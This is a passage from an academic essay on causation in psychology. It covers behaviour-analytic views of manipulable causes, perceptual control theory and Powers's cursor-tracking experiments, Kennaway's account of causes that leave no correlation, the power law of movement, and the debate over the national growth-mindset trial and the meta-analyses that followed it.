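They also claim that researchers only ever observe correlations, and that the idea that one factor has more power than another comes from the surrounding culture. But the results of interventions are not symmetrical. When a therapist lets Rusty have the book until he drops it three times, he screams less in the next session. If someone found a harmless way to stop him screaming for ten minutes, there is no reason to expect that he would then want the book less. A scream does change what the therapist does next, and critics of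 stimulus and response have emphasised such feedback, but a researcher can test the dependence in each direction separately.

Their practical warning is better founded. They note that behaviour analysts who believe they have found the function of a behaviour often overlook the complex field around it and let that one factor dominate treatment. Rusty's results support this, because a clinician who considered only the book would have missed the lessons.

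### Only what someone can change

Steven Hayes and Aaron Brownstein, both behaviour analysts, proposed in 1986 that only something a person could manipulate should count as a cause. (Linda Hayes, Fryling's co-author, is a different person.) They reasoned from the aims of their science, which are to predict and control behaviour. Controlling behaviour requires changing something, and people can't directly change someone else's thoughts, feelings or actions, only the circumstances. So if a teacher says that Rusty screams because he is frustrated, the explanation is incomplete until the teacher adds what frustrated him, and it must be something that someone could change.

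This position gives clinicians the clearest instructions. It also fits a wider philosophy in which a claim is true to the extent that acting on it works. Morris (1997) defends this philosophy in *Some Reflections on Contextualism, Mechanism, and Behavior Analysis*. He accepts an interpretation that makes sense of the facts when nothing better is available, prefers one that yields correct predictions, and is most satisfied by experimental control. By this standard, an astronomer who can predict eclipses to the second but cannot control them has only provisional truth about them, which may make some readers doubt the standard.

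Morris warns that listing more causes does not account for context. Everyone accepts that behaviour has many causes, he writes, and calling some of them "context" still assumes that a full set of causes produces a fixed result. By context he means history, in which each event changes what the next one will mean. For example, Rusty's five minutes with the book end before the session starts, but they change how the book affects him during it.

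The rule confuses what people can change with what matters if "can" means "can at present". Nobody can remove a genetic syndrome from a child, or undo years in which adults gave in to screaming, yet both may help to explain why one child injures himself and another does not. If an effective gene therapy were approved next year, the syndrome would become a cause under the rule, although its past effects would be the same.

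Hayes and Brownstein could answer that a factor need only be manipulable in principle. The syndrome would then count as a cause, and so would the history, because adults could have acted differently. But this would make their view much the same as Woodward's, and clinicians could no longer use it to decide which cause to work on.

A rule that identifies causes by practical control also does little to explain how self-injury began. *Self-reported explanations for self-injury by people with intellectual disabilities*, a review of interview studies, repeats a thirty-year-old criticism that biological and behavioural models plausibly explain how self-injury persists but not how it starts. A child might first hit his ear because an infection made it hurt, then keep hitting it after the infection cleared because adults gave him attention. Ignoring the blows might then stop them, but that would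 not be evidence that attention had started them. Similarly, treating the boy by giving him competing objects to hold does not show that he first hit his head because he lacked them.

The rule works better as advice on which cause to single out than as a definition of a cause. A teacher is right to concentrate on what follows a scream, just as a landlord is right to blame the wiring, but that doesn't mean the other conditions mattered less.

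Steven Hayes (1992), in *Field Theory and the Legitimacy of Causal Constructions*, later tried to accommodate both sides. He argued that in field theory causality has no existence of its own, but that causal talk still has a place in basic and applied science. He considered these views compatible because field theory makes no claims about what ultimately exists. Kantor's followers have reached a similar position. Smith and Figueira de Melo reject reinforcement as a premise of their philosophy because it is a causal idea, but agree that it is extremely useful for predicting and controlling behaviour.

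The compromise is appealing because it changes nothing for a clinician, but it does not explain why some causal talk is useful and some is not. Letting Terry draw until he loses interest nearly stops his throwing in the next session, and nothing in his results suggests that giving him more attention would do the same. That difference does not depend on how anyone describes him. An interventionist would say that this difference is all "cause" needs to mean, and a field theorist who accepts the result could object to little except the use of the word.

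## Tracking a moving cursor: causation in a feedback loop

When Rusty screamed, the adult handed him his book, and his time with the book changed how much he screamed later. A driver is in a much faster loop. What she sees of the road affects how she turns the wheel, and turning the wheel changes what she sees, with no pause in which an experimenter could separate stimulus from response. Psychologists have studied such loops with a simple task in which what a person sees guides their hand but is almost uncorrelated with the hand's position.

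### A cursor and a hidden disturbance

In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, Powers (1978) asked practised subjects to hold a short bar of light, the cursor, level with a row of dots on a screen. They moved the cursor up and down with a control stick, while a computer added a random disturbance to its position that changed slowly over several seconds. The subjects could not see the disturbance, only the cursor, whose position was always the sum of the stick's position and the disturbance.

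In a typical one-minute run, the cursor strayed from its target by only about 2% of its range. Powers calculated correlations, which run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relation. The hand moved opposite to the invisible disturbance, and the correlation between them was normally stronger than 0.99. The correlation between the hand and the visible cursor was normally weaker than 0.1. Powers had earlier used regular waves as disturbances, but he switched to random numbers that would take 37,000 hours to repeat after a critic suggested that people were memorising the waves.

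Powers reported typical results and did not say how many people he tested, but the psychologist Richard Marken has put a version of the task online for anyone to try. Marken (2014) reports in *Nature of Control* that the correlation between cursor and mouse usually falls between −0.2 and 0.2, while that between mouse and disturbance is usually stronger than −0.99. Marken and a colleague also tested people with disturbances of differing difficulty. If the cursor drove the hand in a one-way chain, the correlation between them should have been higher when people tracked better, but it was very low however well they tracked.

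The hand might be responding to some feature of the cursor's movement that these correlations don't capture. Marken (2014), in *Stimulus-Response vs. Control*, tests this by repeating the disturbance from the first 30 seconds of a run in the next 30. He reasons that if any feature of the cursor's movement causes the hand's movements, that feature should repeat when the hand's movements do. The hand movements in the two halves typically correlate at about 0.99, but the cursor movements correlate near 0 and rarely above 0.3. Memory does not explain the repeated hand movements, because people who close their eyes for the second half and try to repeat them do so poorly, and the cursor ends up far from the target.

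Marken concludes that no aspect of what the person sees seems to cause the response, although he adds that the cursor and the hand affect each other at the same time. The first claim is too strong. The disturbance is the same in both halves, so the hand's position differs between them by exactly as much as the cursor's does. A difference of a few millimetres is small compared with the hand's wide sweeps but may be as large as the cursor's whole movement. If the hand moves ten times as much as the cursor, the hand movements in the two halves can correlate at 0.99 even though the cursor movements are uncorrelated.

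Closing the eyes gives better evidence about causes because it is an intervention. When the person cannot see the cursor, their hand no longer counters the disturbance.

### How a cause can leave no correlation

Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, analyses a simple mathematical model that produces the same pattern. Let c be the cursor's distance from the target, h the hand's position and d the disturbance, all in the same units:

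c = h + d

rate of change of h = −k × c

The first equation describes the screen and the second describes the person. The further the cursor is from the target, the faster the hand moves to bring it back, and k sets how fast. The hand stops moving when the cursor is on target, wherever the hand is.

If k is large, a small error produces a fast correction, so c stays close to zero. Then h + d is also close to zero, so the hand's movement is nearly equal and opposite to the disturbance.

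To see why the hand and the cursor are uncorrelated, rearrange the second equation:

c = −(rate of change of h) / k

The cursor's position depends on how fast the hand is moving, and says nothing directly about where the hand is. Over a long enough time, a quantity that fluctuates within fixed limits is uncorrelated with its own rate of change. The hand passes through each position going up about as often as it does coming down, so the two directions cancel out. Kennaway's proof uses the fact that the average of h times its rate of change, over a run of length T, is

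(h² at the end − h² at the start) / 2T

This is zero if the hand ends where it began, and otherwise shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer.

For example, suppose the disturbance swings smoothly 10 cm to either side about every 12.6 seconds, and k is 10 per second. The positions in centimetres, with right as positive, are roughly:

| Moment | Disturbance | Hand | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance furthest right | 10 | −10 | 0 |
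| Disturbance in the middle, moving left | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Disturbance furthest left | −10 | 10 | 0 |
| Disturbance in the middle, moving right | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The cursor is furthest from its target when the hand is near the middle and moving fastest. When the hand is at either extreme, it is briefly still and the cursor is on target. Over a full cycle, the hand's correlation with the cursor is zero, and its correlation with the disturbance is −0.999. Kennaway got almost the same correlations, 0.002 and −0.999, from a 1,000-second simulation with a random disturbance.

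This result depends on how the person corrects errors. Suppose the hand's position, rather than its speed, is proportional to the error, with h = −30c. Then c = d/31, so the cursor still moves only about 3% as much as the disturbance, but the hand and the cursor now have a correlation of −1. In one of Kennaway's examples, a controller of this kind has a correlation of 1.000 between its error and its output.

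Mansell and Carey (2015), in *A perceptual control revolution?*, support the theory that Powers built on such experiments. They say it predicts that when a person controls an input, that input will have no reliable statistical relationship with the person's actions. This is true of people who correct errors roughly as in Kennaway's equation, as Powers's data suggested his subjects did, but not of control in general.

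However, the equation does not explain why the cursor moved differently when Marken repeated the same disturbance. Without noise, it would have moved the same way both times, so most of the remaining error presumably comes from variation in the person, such as an unsteady hand. Such noise could also weaken the correlation when the hand's position is proportional to the error, so we can't tell from a low correlation which kind of loop produced it.

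### The behavioural illusion

Powers's *perceptual control theory* holds that people and animals act to keep certain perceptions close to values set inside them. On this view, many psychology experiments are misleading. An experimenter changes something in the surroundings, records what the person does and treats the relation between the two as a fact about the person. But if the person is acting to cancel the effect of the change, the relation may show only what it takes to cancel it. Powers called this mistake the *behavioural illusion*.

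Powers demonstrated this by reprogramming the computer so that a small movement of the stick shifted the cursor up to three times as far near the edges of the screen as at the centre. Subjects tracked as accurately as before, and most noticed no difference. But the graph of hand position against disturbance was now a curve instead of a straight line, and its shape was the inverse of the function he had programmed. A psychologist unaware of the program might have taken the curve for a law of human movement.

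Marken (2009), in *You Say You Had a Revolution*, gives the example of a cyclist who brakes for a pedestrian and has to squeeze the brakes differently on a wet road than on a dry one. A change in the road alone, from dry to wet, may therefore make her seem more responsive to pedestrians.

Powers applied the same idea to rats that press a lever for food. Suppose a rat acts to keep its food at two pellets a minute. If each pellet costs 10 presses, it will press 20 times a minute, and if each costs 20, it will press 40 times. More generally:

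presses = price of a pellet × (pellets wanted − free pellets)

If each pellet takes 20 presses, one free pellet a minute should reduce pressing to 20 presses a minute, and two should stop it. Powers reports that animals do press faster when each pellet takes more presses, and press less when they get free food, though he made an exception for extreme press requirements. Someone who recorded only how pressing varies with the number of presses required, as one of Skinner's functional relations, would have learned that the rat keeps its food supply steady and at what level. The proportional rise in pressing would come from the press requirement.

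### Finding the controlled variable

In Marken's *Doing Research on Purpose* (2014), the aim of research is to find the purposes of behaviour rather than its causes. In practice this means finding which perception a person is controlling. An experimenter guesses which variable that is, applies disturbances that should change it and checks whether it stays nearly constant. If it does, the experimenter looks for the action that opposes the disturbances and checks that the person cannot control the variable without perceiving it.

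Powers tried this with four cursors side by side, each with its own disturbance. The stick moved the first and third in one direction and the second and fourth in the other. Subjects chose one cursor to hold steady. Since the stick affected all four, nobody could identify the chosen cursor just by watching the hand.

Powers calculated how much each cursor should have varied if the hand and that cursor's disturbance had been unrelated, and compared this with how much it did vary. The variances of unrelated quantities add, so if the hand and the disturbance each contribute a variance of 100, the cursor's variance should be about 200. A variance of 2 would show that the hand was cancelling the disturbance. Only the chosen cursor varied far less than expected. When Powers covered it with a cardboard strip, the subject lost control of it, but covering the others made no difference.

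Subjects could also control more abstract things, such as whether two cursors stayed level with each other while both wandered up and down. An onlooker could easily miss what a subject was controlling. In *Control blindness*, Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017) asked people to work out what someone was doing as they tried to control the position of a knot joining two rubber bands, and most got it wrong.

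Marken's example for wild animals is a beaver building a dam. If the beaver is controlling the sound of running water, it should pile material around a loudspeaker that plays the sound. He says nobody has tested this systematically, though some observations suggest that beavers control the sound. The theory has also guided work on baseball. Mansell and Carey describe a model in which a fielder reaches a fly ball by controlling the sideways position of the ball's image on the retina and the speed at which the image moves, without predicting the ball's path.

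### Is the cursor still a cause?

An interventionist such as Woodward can describe the tracking task in ordinary causal terms. Changing the disturbance changes the hand's movements, so the disturbance is one of their causes. Marken accepts that experimenters will see such a relation with or without a feedback loop, but he objects to their treating its shape as evidence of how the person works.

The cursor is a cause too, but it is harder to intervene on. Kennaway points out that anyone who tries to set a controlled variable must either overpower the control system or merely add another disturbance. A computer could overpower the person by disconnecting the stick and fixing the cursor 1 cm to the right of the target. According to Kennaway's equation, the hand would then move left at a steady speed until it could go no further. This would show that the cursor's position affects the hand, although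 the movement would look nothing like normal tracking.

Physiologists have faced the same problem in research on standing. In *Observations from unperturbed closed loop systems cannot indicate causality*, van der Kooij and van der Helm (2005) criticised a study of how calf muscles move when people stand quietly. The study used methods such as cross-correlation, which are wrong for a feedback loop that nobody has disturbed from outside. Researchers can find out how people keep their balance by pushing them, because a push from outside is an intervention.

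Researchers who can't intervene often try to infer causes from correlations alone. Many of their methods assume *faithfulness*, which means roughly that if one thing affects another, the two will be correlated unless the structure of causes itself implies otherwise. The usual defence is that for this assumption to fail, several influences would have to cancel exactly, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. Kennaway replies that a control system cancels disturbances because of how it works, so researchers won't recover the correlation by collecting more data or slightly changing the system's settings.

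His example is a candle placed next to a room's thermostat. The candle warms the thermostat, so the furnace burns less and the rest of the room gets colder. Someone who noticed only that the furnace burns less when a candle is present might search the furnace for a candle detector.

Data can contain evidence of a cause even when an expected correlation is missing. In Kennaway's model the cursor's position is perfectly correlated with the speed of the hand, so an experimenter who measured speed would find the connection at once. In a real person, reaction time and noise would weaken this correlation. An experimenter who recorded positions only every few seconds could not work out the speed and would probably miss the connection.

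Many experiments also lack a tight feedback loop. Powers warned against assuming that every example of behaviour involves control. When Lafferty and colleagues shone light into a mouse's brain, the mouse's chewing didn't reduce the light. Marken mentions a classic experiment in which people saw two drawings of objects at different angles and had to say whether the objects were the same, but their answers didn't change the angle between the drawings.

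Supporters of the theory can reply that people in such experiments control something more abstract, such as whether their answer matches what they see. Mansell and Carey report that Marken modelled a colour-discrimination task this way, and that his model fitted people's responses better than a stimulus-response model once he added a disturbance. The supporters may be right, but the two drawings don't determine how much longer a person should take when the angle is larger, so the extra time is evidence about the person even if the person is also controlling something.

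### Slowing down on tight curves

People drawing a curve tend to slow down where it bends sharply. Their speed is roughly proportional to the cube root of the curve's radius, so they move about half as fast where the radius is one eighth as large. Researchers call this the *power law of movement*, and many think it reveals something about how the body produces movement. In 2017 Marken and Dennis Shaffer argued that the law is a behavioural illusion. Zago and colleagues rejected this argument, as did Taylor separately, and Marken and Shaffer (2018) replied in *The power law as behavioral illusion*.

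One of their arguments is mathematical. For any curved movement,

speed = (radius)^⅓ × D^⅓

where D is a quantity calculated from the movement's velocity and acceleration. Marken and Shaffer argue that researchers who compare speed with radius and leave out D will find an exponent near one third because of the mathematics. How far the exponent is from one third depends on how strongly D is correlated with the radius.

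The critics are right that the equation is an identity. It is true of every movement, so it can't explain why people slow down. For example, an ellipse 16 cm long and 8 cm wide has a radius of curvature of 2 cm at the tips and 16 cm at the flattest points. If someone draws it by combining two smooth oscillations, one lengthwise and one crosswise, D is constant and the pen moves half as fast at the tips as at the flattest points, which matches the power law. If someone draws the same ellipse at constant speed, the power law fails, but the equation is still true because D is eight times as large at the tips. We still need to explain why people usually draw in a way that keeps D roughly unrelated to the radius.

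Marken and Shaffer get some support from work they cite by Maoz and colleagues, who generated movements at random and found exponents that differed from the ideal value by only 0.05 on average. An exponent near one third is therefore weak evidence of any special mechanism in the body. But Zago and colleagues take the same work to show that the law is real and that researchers should study what makes D vary.

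Marken and Shaffer also ran a version of the tracking task. A person moved a cursor in ellipses for 30 seconds while a hidden disturbance pushed it, so the mouse had to follow a very different path. In a typical trial, the cursor's movement gave an exponent of 0.30, close to the power law's. The mouse's movement gave 0.05, and the radius of its path explained only 1% of the variation in its speed.

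The power law therefore described the movement the person was controlling but not the hand movements that produced it. Perceptual control theory predicts this, and it is a good reason not to read the law as a description of muscle forces. Marken and Shaffer go further, saying that the law's exponent gives no information about the mechanisms that produce the movement. Marken, Kennaway and Gulrez (2022) still count the law as an illusion in *Behavioral illusions*. But in the trial with the disturbance, the person kept slowing the cursor on the tight curves even though this required quite different hand movements. Something in the person must account for that pattern, whether a habit, a preference or a limit on how the brain plans movement, and the experiment was not designed to find out which.

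## A lesson on intelligence given in many schools

Experimenters can learn a good deal from a single subject when the same person can track a cursor hundreds of times. A pupil goes through her first year of high school only once, so nobody can observe the grades she would have earned after a different lesson. Researchers who test lessons have to compare groups of pupils, which gives them an estimate of the lesson's average effect.

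### Less than an hour online

The psychologist Carol Dweck calls the belief that people can develop their intellectual abilities a *growth mindset*, and the belief that they can't change them much a *fixed mindset*. In *A national experiment reveals where a growth mindset improves achievement* (2019), Yeager, Hanselman and colleagues, including Dweck, tested whether teaching a growth mindset raises grades.

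The researchers drew a random sample of 139 schools from about 12,000 regular public high schools in the United States. Sixty-five took part and supplied grades, for a total of 12,490 pupils, mostly aged 14 or 15. A computer program assigned each pupil at random to one of two online lessons, so every school had pupils in both groups. In the growth mindset lesson, pupils learned that the brain is like a muscle that grows stronger when it learns hard things, and explained this to a future pupil who was struggling. The comparison lesson was also about the brain but left out beliefs about intelligence. Each lesson took two sessions of about 25 minutes, roughly three weeks apart.

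The main outcome was a pupil's average grade in the core subjects at the end of the year, on a four-point scale. The analysis focused on the 6,320 pupils whose earlier grades were at or below their school's median, because similar pupils had gained from earlier mindset lessons and had more room to improve. Those who took the growth mindset lesson finished 0.10 grade points higher than those who did not, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.16. Among those who took it, 41% had an average below 2.0 (a D or an F), compared with 46% of those who did not.

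The gain of 0.10 points is 0.11 standard deviations. This is small, but so are most gains in education. Yeager and colleagues compare it with a group of promising secondary-school programmes funded by the US government. Their median effect was 0.03 standard deviations, and they typically cost several thousand dollars per pupil.

### Where grades rose most

The lesson changed what pupils said about intelligence by about the same amount in every school, but its effect on grades varied. Yeager and colleagues estimate that the effect had a standard deviation of 0.09 grade points across schools, nearly as large as the average effect itself. If the effects follow a bell curve, the effect is between −0.08 and 0.28 grade points in 95% of schools, and the lesson lowers grades slightly in about one school in eight. The evidence for this variation is not very strong, because chance would produce this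 much apparent variation about 4% of the time even if the effect were the same everywhere.

The team had named two conditions that might matter, one of which was how well the school's pupils performed overall. They expected the lesson to do little in the highest-achieving schools, which already have ample means to prevent failure, and perhaps little in the lowest-achieving ones, where pupils might lack good teaching to take advantage of. They were right about the highest-achieving schools. They found no support for their expectation about the lowest-achieving schools, but their estimate there was imprecise.

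The other condition was whether a pupil's peers sought out difficult work. At the end of the second session, pupils chose maths problems for a worksheet, some hard and instructive, others easy. The researchers used the choices of pupils in the comparison group to measure each school's norm. The lesson raised grades more where those pupils chose more of the hard problems:

| Outcome | Schools | Effect of the lesson |
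|---|---|---|
| Core grades, lower-achieving pupils | All | 0.10 points |
| Core grades, lower-achieving pupils | Low and medium achievement, norms in the third quarter | 0.14 points |
| Core grades, lower-achieving pupils | Low and medium achievement, norms in the top quarter | 0.18 points |
| Taking advanced maths the next year, all pupils | Top quarter for achievement | 4 percentage points |
| Taking advanced maths the next year, all pupils | The rest | 2 percentage points |

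The lesson seems to have needed support from peers, although it would have been reasonable to expect it to help most where peers discouraged hard work, by making up for their influence. The last two rows come from an exploratory analysis of 41 schools. High-achieving schools showed the smaller effect on grades but the larger effect on the choice of courses, so how well a school suits the lesson can depend on which outcome is measured.

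In 2022 many of the same researchers published *Teacher mindsets help explain where a growth-mindset intervention does and doesn't work*. They matched 9,167 pupil records from the study with 223 maths teachers and found that the lesson raised maths grades when the teacher also held a growth mindset, but had no clear effect otherwise. According to *Teachers' Growth Mindset, Perceived School Climate, and Perceived Parental Autonomy Support*, teachers with this belief tend to give encouraging feedback. Such feedback might help pupils retain what the lesson taught them.

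### What random assignment shows

The study assigned pupils to lessons at random, so the two groups differed only by chance in ability, family, teachers and everything else that came before the lesson. The confidence interval allows for such differences. The study is therefore good evidence that the lesson raised the average grade of lower-achieving pupils in these schools.

An average gain of 0.10 doesn't show how many pupils benefited. Every pupil could have gained a tenth of a point, or one in ten could have gained a whole point and the others nothing. Each pupil took only one of the lessons, so the average alone cannot distinguish these cases.

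The study also didn't assign ambitious pupils to schools at random. Schools where pupils choose hard problems may also have better teachers, calmer classrooms or more parents who went to college, and the lesson's effect could depend on any of these instead. Yeager and colleagues acknowledge that they can't draw causal conclusions about the norms, because they measured the norms without manipulating them. The same is true of the teachers' beliefs. A head teacher who persuaded pupils to choose harder problems might find that the lesson worked no better than before.

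Each school is thus a small randomised experiment, but the norms were not randomly assigned to schools, so comparing schools is more like comparing asbestos workers with other men. Testing the norms properly would require changing them in randomly chosen schools and giving the lesson both there and in schools where the norms were unchanged.

### A hall of mirrors

If peers and teachers both matter, the effect of peers may depend on the teacher, and that combination may work differently in large and small schools. The educational psychologist Lee Cronbach had spent years looking for teaching methods that suit some pupils better than others, and he found that these interactions between method and pupil were themselves unstable. In *Beyond the Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology* (1975) he wrote that anyone who attends to interactions enters "a hall of mirrors that extends to infinity".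 However many interactions researchers test, they can always imagine a more complicated one.

Ten conditions that are each either present or absent form 45 pairs, 120 sets of three and 1,024 complete combinations. A study of 65 schools can't include a tenth of the complete combinations. Tests of interactions also need far larger samples than tests of average effects, as Wahlsten showed in his argument about mice. Cronbach concluded that a general finding in such a field is only a working hypothesis, which people should check against local conditions wherever they use it. He also thought that findings become less accurate as societies change.

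Christopher Bryan, Elizabeth Tipton and David Yeager drew a more hopeful conclusion in 2021, in *Behavioural science is unlikely to change the world without a heterogeneity revolution*. They argued that researchers too often test an idea on whoever is convenient and treat variation in its effect as a nuisance, so when the next study gives a different answer, nobody can tell why. They wanted researchers to sample people and settings from a defined population, measure the conditions that might matter and expect effects to vary. The national study, which Tipton and Yeager had both worked on, is the kind of research they wanted.

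This answers part of Cronbach's worry. Researchers can't test every interaction, but they can estimate how much an effect varies across a representative sample of schools. That estimate puts an upper limit on how much all the differences between schools, including those nobody has thought of, can together change the effect. If the effect hardly varied, there would be little reason to look for interactions with the school. With a standard deviation of 0.09 around an average of 0.10, looking for them seems worthwhile. However, the estimate applies only to the kinds of school in the sample, and it doesn't cover differences between pupils in the same school.

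### Taking the lesson somewhere else

In *Understanding and Misunderstanding Randomized Controlled Trials* (2017), the economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright argue that people expect too much of randomised trials. They say trials help to build knowledge only when researchers combine them with theory and other methods to discover why something works. A trial's estimate applies to its own sample, and extending it to anyone else needs a separate justification, even when the sample came from the population in question. They add that participants are usually a selected group, and sometimes simply those who were convenient to recruit.

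The national study has a better basis for generalizing than most, because it began with a random sample of schools. Fewer than half of those schools are in the analysis, but the ones included closely resembled the full list on eight measures of achievement and pupil background. This supports applying the average to American public high schools in about 2015. It gives much less support for using the lesson in private schools, in other countries or with younger children.

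Cartwright uses the term *support factors* for the other conditions a cause needs in order to work, and she connects them with Mackie's INUS conditions. A lesson about intelligence can't raise grades on its own, just as a short circuit can't burn down a house without flammable material. In *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie give the example of a programme that taught mothers how to feed young children. It appeared to succeed in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, but a similar programme did little in Bangladesh. In many Bangladeshi households, men bought the food and a mother-in-law decided how to share it out, so the mothers could not act on what they had learned.

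Anyone who knows the support factors and how common they are in a new place can adjust the average. Suppose the lesson adds 0.16 grade points in schools with ambitious peers and 0.04 in the rest. If half of all schools are of each kind, the average gain is 0.10. In a district where only one school in five has ambitious peers, the expected gain is

0.2 × 0.16 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.064

This applies Lewontin's point about the mix of cages to prediction. The forecast holds only if the lesson's effect depends on peers, or on something that reliably accompanies ambitious peers. If the lesson worked in the original study because the ambitious schools also had better teachers, and the schools in the new district don't, the forecast will be wrong.

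### The critics' count

Macnamara and Burgoyne (2022), in *Do Growth Mindset Interventions Impact Students' Academic Achievement?*, combined 63 studies of such lessons, covering 97,672 pupils. The average effect was 0.05 standard deviations, which was not significant after they corrected for the tendency of journals to publish positive results. The effect was 0.04 in the 13 studies that had found a change in pupils' mindsets, and 0.02 in the six studies of highest quality, with a confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.10. None of the conditions considered important in mindset theory, such as poverty or academic difficulty, significantly changed the effect. They concluded that the apparent benefits probably come from poor study design, flawed reporting and bias.

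A second meta-analysis, published by Jeni Burnette and colleagues in the same journal in 2023, seemed more favourable. It singled out "focal" groups, the pupils whom the original researchers had expected to benefit most. *Individual Responses versus Aggregate Group-Level Results* reports that where researchers had delivered the lesson as planned, the effect was 0.14 in focal groups and 0.04 in other pupils. But *Growth mindset and socioeconomic inequality in academic achievement across seventy-three PISA countries* points out that, on these figures, the results of future lessons would vary widely, with a 95% range from −0.08 to 0.35.

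The two sides disagree less about the average effect than their conclusions suggest. In the national study, the effect was 0.11 for the lower-achieving half of pupils and, in the figures both sides use, −0.01 for the other half. The average for all pupils would then be about 0.05, the same as Macnamara and Burgoyne found across all 63 studies, including the national one. The two sides dispute whether the difference between the groups is real.

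In *Why Meta-Analyses of Growth Mindset and Other Interventions Should Follow Best Practices* (2023), Tipton, Bryan and colleagues, again including Yeager, object to asking only whether an intervention has an effect. They reanalysed the critics' data and reported a significant benefit for pupils at risk of poor grades.

In their reply, *A Spotlight on Bias in the Growth Mindset Intervention Literature* (2023), Macnamara and Burgoyne say the reanalysis changed the data for more than a third of the studies. One example is a trial in Peru, for which Macnamara and Burgoyne had entered an average effect of 0.02. Tipton and colleagues split the trial by region and classed only the schools outside the capital, Lima, as high-risk. Effects were between 0.23 and 0.35 in those schools and near zero in Lima. According to the reply, pupils in both places had very low achievement. Something about Lima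 may well have stopped the lesson from working there, but a difference in the risk of poor grades is unlikely to be the reason if that risk was high in both places.

Macnamara and Burgoyne also object that the focal groups had little in common. They included women in one study, pupils from poor families in another and pupils with fixed mindsets in a third. If the original researchers chose some of these groups after seeing the results, we would expect larger effects in focal groups by chance alone. This is a serious objection to Burnette's comparison, because readers are left not knowing which characteristic to look for in a new school.

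This objection is weaker against the national study, whose team used one definition of lower achievement throughout and asked statisticians who didn't know the hypotheses to repeat the analysis. But the critics say that the team wrote its analysis plan after examining part of the data, and that other researchers who reanalysed the study found a gain of 0.06 grade points instead of 0.10.

The critics' own tests are also open to doubt. They tested 11 possible influences one at a time, because testing them all together would have needed over 200 effect sizes, about twice as many as they had. Tests like these could miss a condition that matters. The critics also found that authors who stood to gain financially were two and a half times as likely to report positive effects. This is a good reason for caution, but nobody assigned the incentives at random, and researchers who sell a lesson may have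 spent longer improving it. Oyserman (2023), in *Culturally fluent theories*, suggests a subtler bias, that people check an idea less carefully when it fits what their culture takes for granted.

### Context as an excuse

When a study fails to repeat an earlier result, a defender of that result can nearly always find some difference in the setting. *Relationships between growth mindsets and math achievement across socioeconomic status* notes that in replications with Chinese samples, growth mindset had little or no relation to the expected academic outcomes. This could be because Chinese schools already stress effort so much that an individual's belief makes no difference, but we would also see a weak relation if mindset mattered little anywhere.

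Many Labs 2, a large replication project that Richard Klein and colleagues published in 2018, tested this kind of defence on 28 findings from psychology. Teams repeated the experiments with the same materials in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories, testing each finding in about half of the samples. Fifteen of the 28 effects appeared again in the original direction, and the median effect size fell from 0.60 to 0.15. Eleven effects varied significantly between samples, mostly the larger ones, and only one of the eleven was close to zero on average.

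This makes it harder to argue that the failed effects were real but needed the right setting. If an effect of 0.60 occurred in a quarter of the samples and there was no effect in the rest, the average would be 0.15 and the standard deviation between samples would be about 0.26. Only one of the 28 effects varied by more than 0.20. For most of the failures, there was no sign of a group of places where the experiment worked.

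The project doesn't show that context rarely matters. Most of its experiments took a few minutes, and the teams did not choose sites to vary a condition that a theory had identified. A pupil's surroundings have more time to influence a grade earned over a year. Crabbe's mouse experiments also showed that an effect can differ between laboratories that had tried to make everything the same. Researchers have to measure the stability of each effect separately, and results from 28 others are at most a guide to what to expect.

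An explanation based on context deserves more trust when researchers name the condition in advance, predict which way it will change the effect, and measure it. Yeager and colleagues did this for school achievement, and the data did not support one of their two expectations. This counts in favour of the method because it shows that the data could contradict them. The result for peer norms still needs to be tested in a new sample of schools, since the confidence interval for that interaction ran from 0.01 to 0.21.

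### What the lesson changed in the pupils

The intervention discussed so far is a lesson, but mindset theory is about a belief. The philosopher Markus Eronen argued in 2020 that psychological interventions are usually *fat-handed*, meaning that they change several mental variables at once. If grades then rise, we can't tell which variable was responsible. He added that measures of mental states are often too poor for us to tell what the intervention changed.

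Mindset lessons teach that intelligence can grow, but many also encourage pupils to work harder, suggest ways to study or tell inspiring stories. Macnamara and Burgoyne describe two attempts to separate the effects of these parts. Li and Bates found in 2019 that students encouraged to work hard did equally well whether or not they were also told that intelligence is fixed. In 2018, Polley gave two groups the same advice and encouragement but told only one that the brain grows stronger with learning, and the groups' achievement did not differ significantly. Neither result rules out a modest effect of the belief itself, but both suggest that encouragement may account for some of the lessons' effect.

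Yeager and colleagues accept that they cannot separate the message about intelligence from the message about effort. Their lesson didn't tell pupils outright to work hard, and they doubt that merely mentioning effort would raise grades, because teenagers hear about it from adults all the time. This common-sense argument is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

Measuring pupils' mindsets after the lesson is less useful than it might seem. A pupil who has just read that intelligence can grow may agree because she knows that answer is expected. Macnamara and Burgoyne also cite a study by Limeri and colleagues, in which about a third of undergraduates took "intelligence" on the standard questionnaire to mean knowledge, which obviously can grow. In a 2018 meta-analysis that Macnamara worked on, lessons had a significant effect on achievement where they failed to change the measured mindset,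 but not where they changed it.

Eronen's objection applies when the lesson affects a pupil's effort by a separate route from her belief that intelligence can grow, such as direct encouragement. If she tries harder *because* of that belief, the extra effort is part of how the belief works and isn't a problem. Experimenters can block some of the separate routes, as Polley did, but it may be impossible to change one belief without changing closely related ones, since a pupil who becomes convinced that ability grows through effort has already changed her mind about effort.

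The claim about the lesson still holds. The trial gives direct evidence on whether the whole package raises grades, which is what a school planning to use the same package needs to know. Someone who wants to shorten the lesson, or to cite the trial as proof of mindset theory, needs to know which part was responsible, and the trial is weak evidence for that.

### Beliefs as events

Eronen thinks that mental variables are hard to change one at a time. In *Toward a Process Approach in Psychology* (2022), the Dutch psychologists Paul van Geert and Naomi de Ruiter go further and say that the mind does not work as a set of separate variables, each with its own effect. In their view, what psychologists measure as a fixed quantity is a pattern in a continuing process, and each moment's events help to reproduce or change that pattern.

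A mindset would then consist in what happens when a pupil gets a bad mark, her teacher comments on it, her friends shrug and she opens the book again or doesn't. It would not be something that a lesson puts into her head and that later combines with a separate factor, the school's norms. De Ruiter and Sander Thomaes have developed an account of mindsets along these lines. It fits the finding about teachers rather well, since a teacher who expects pupils to improve takes part in many such moments.

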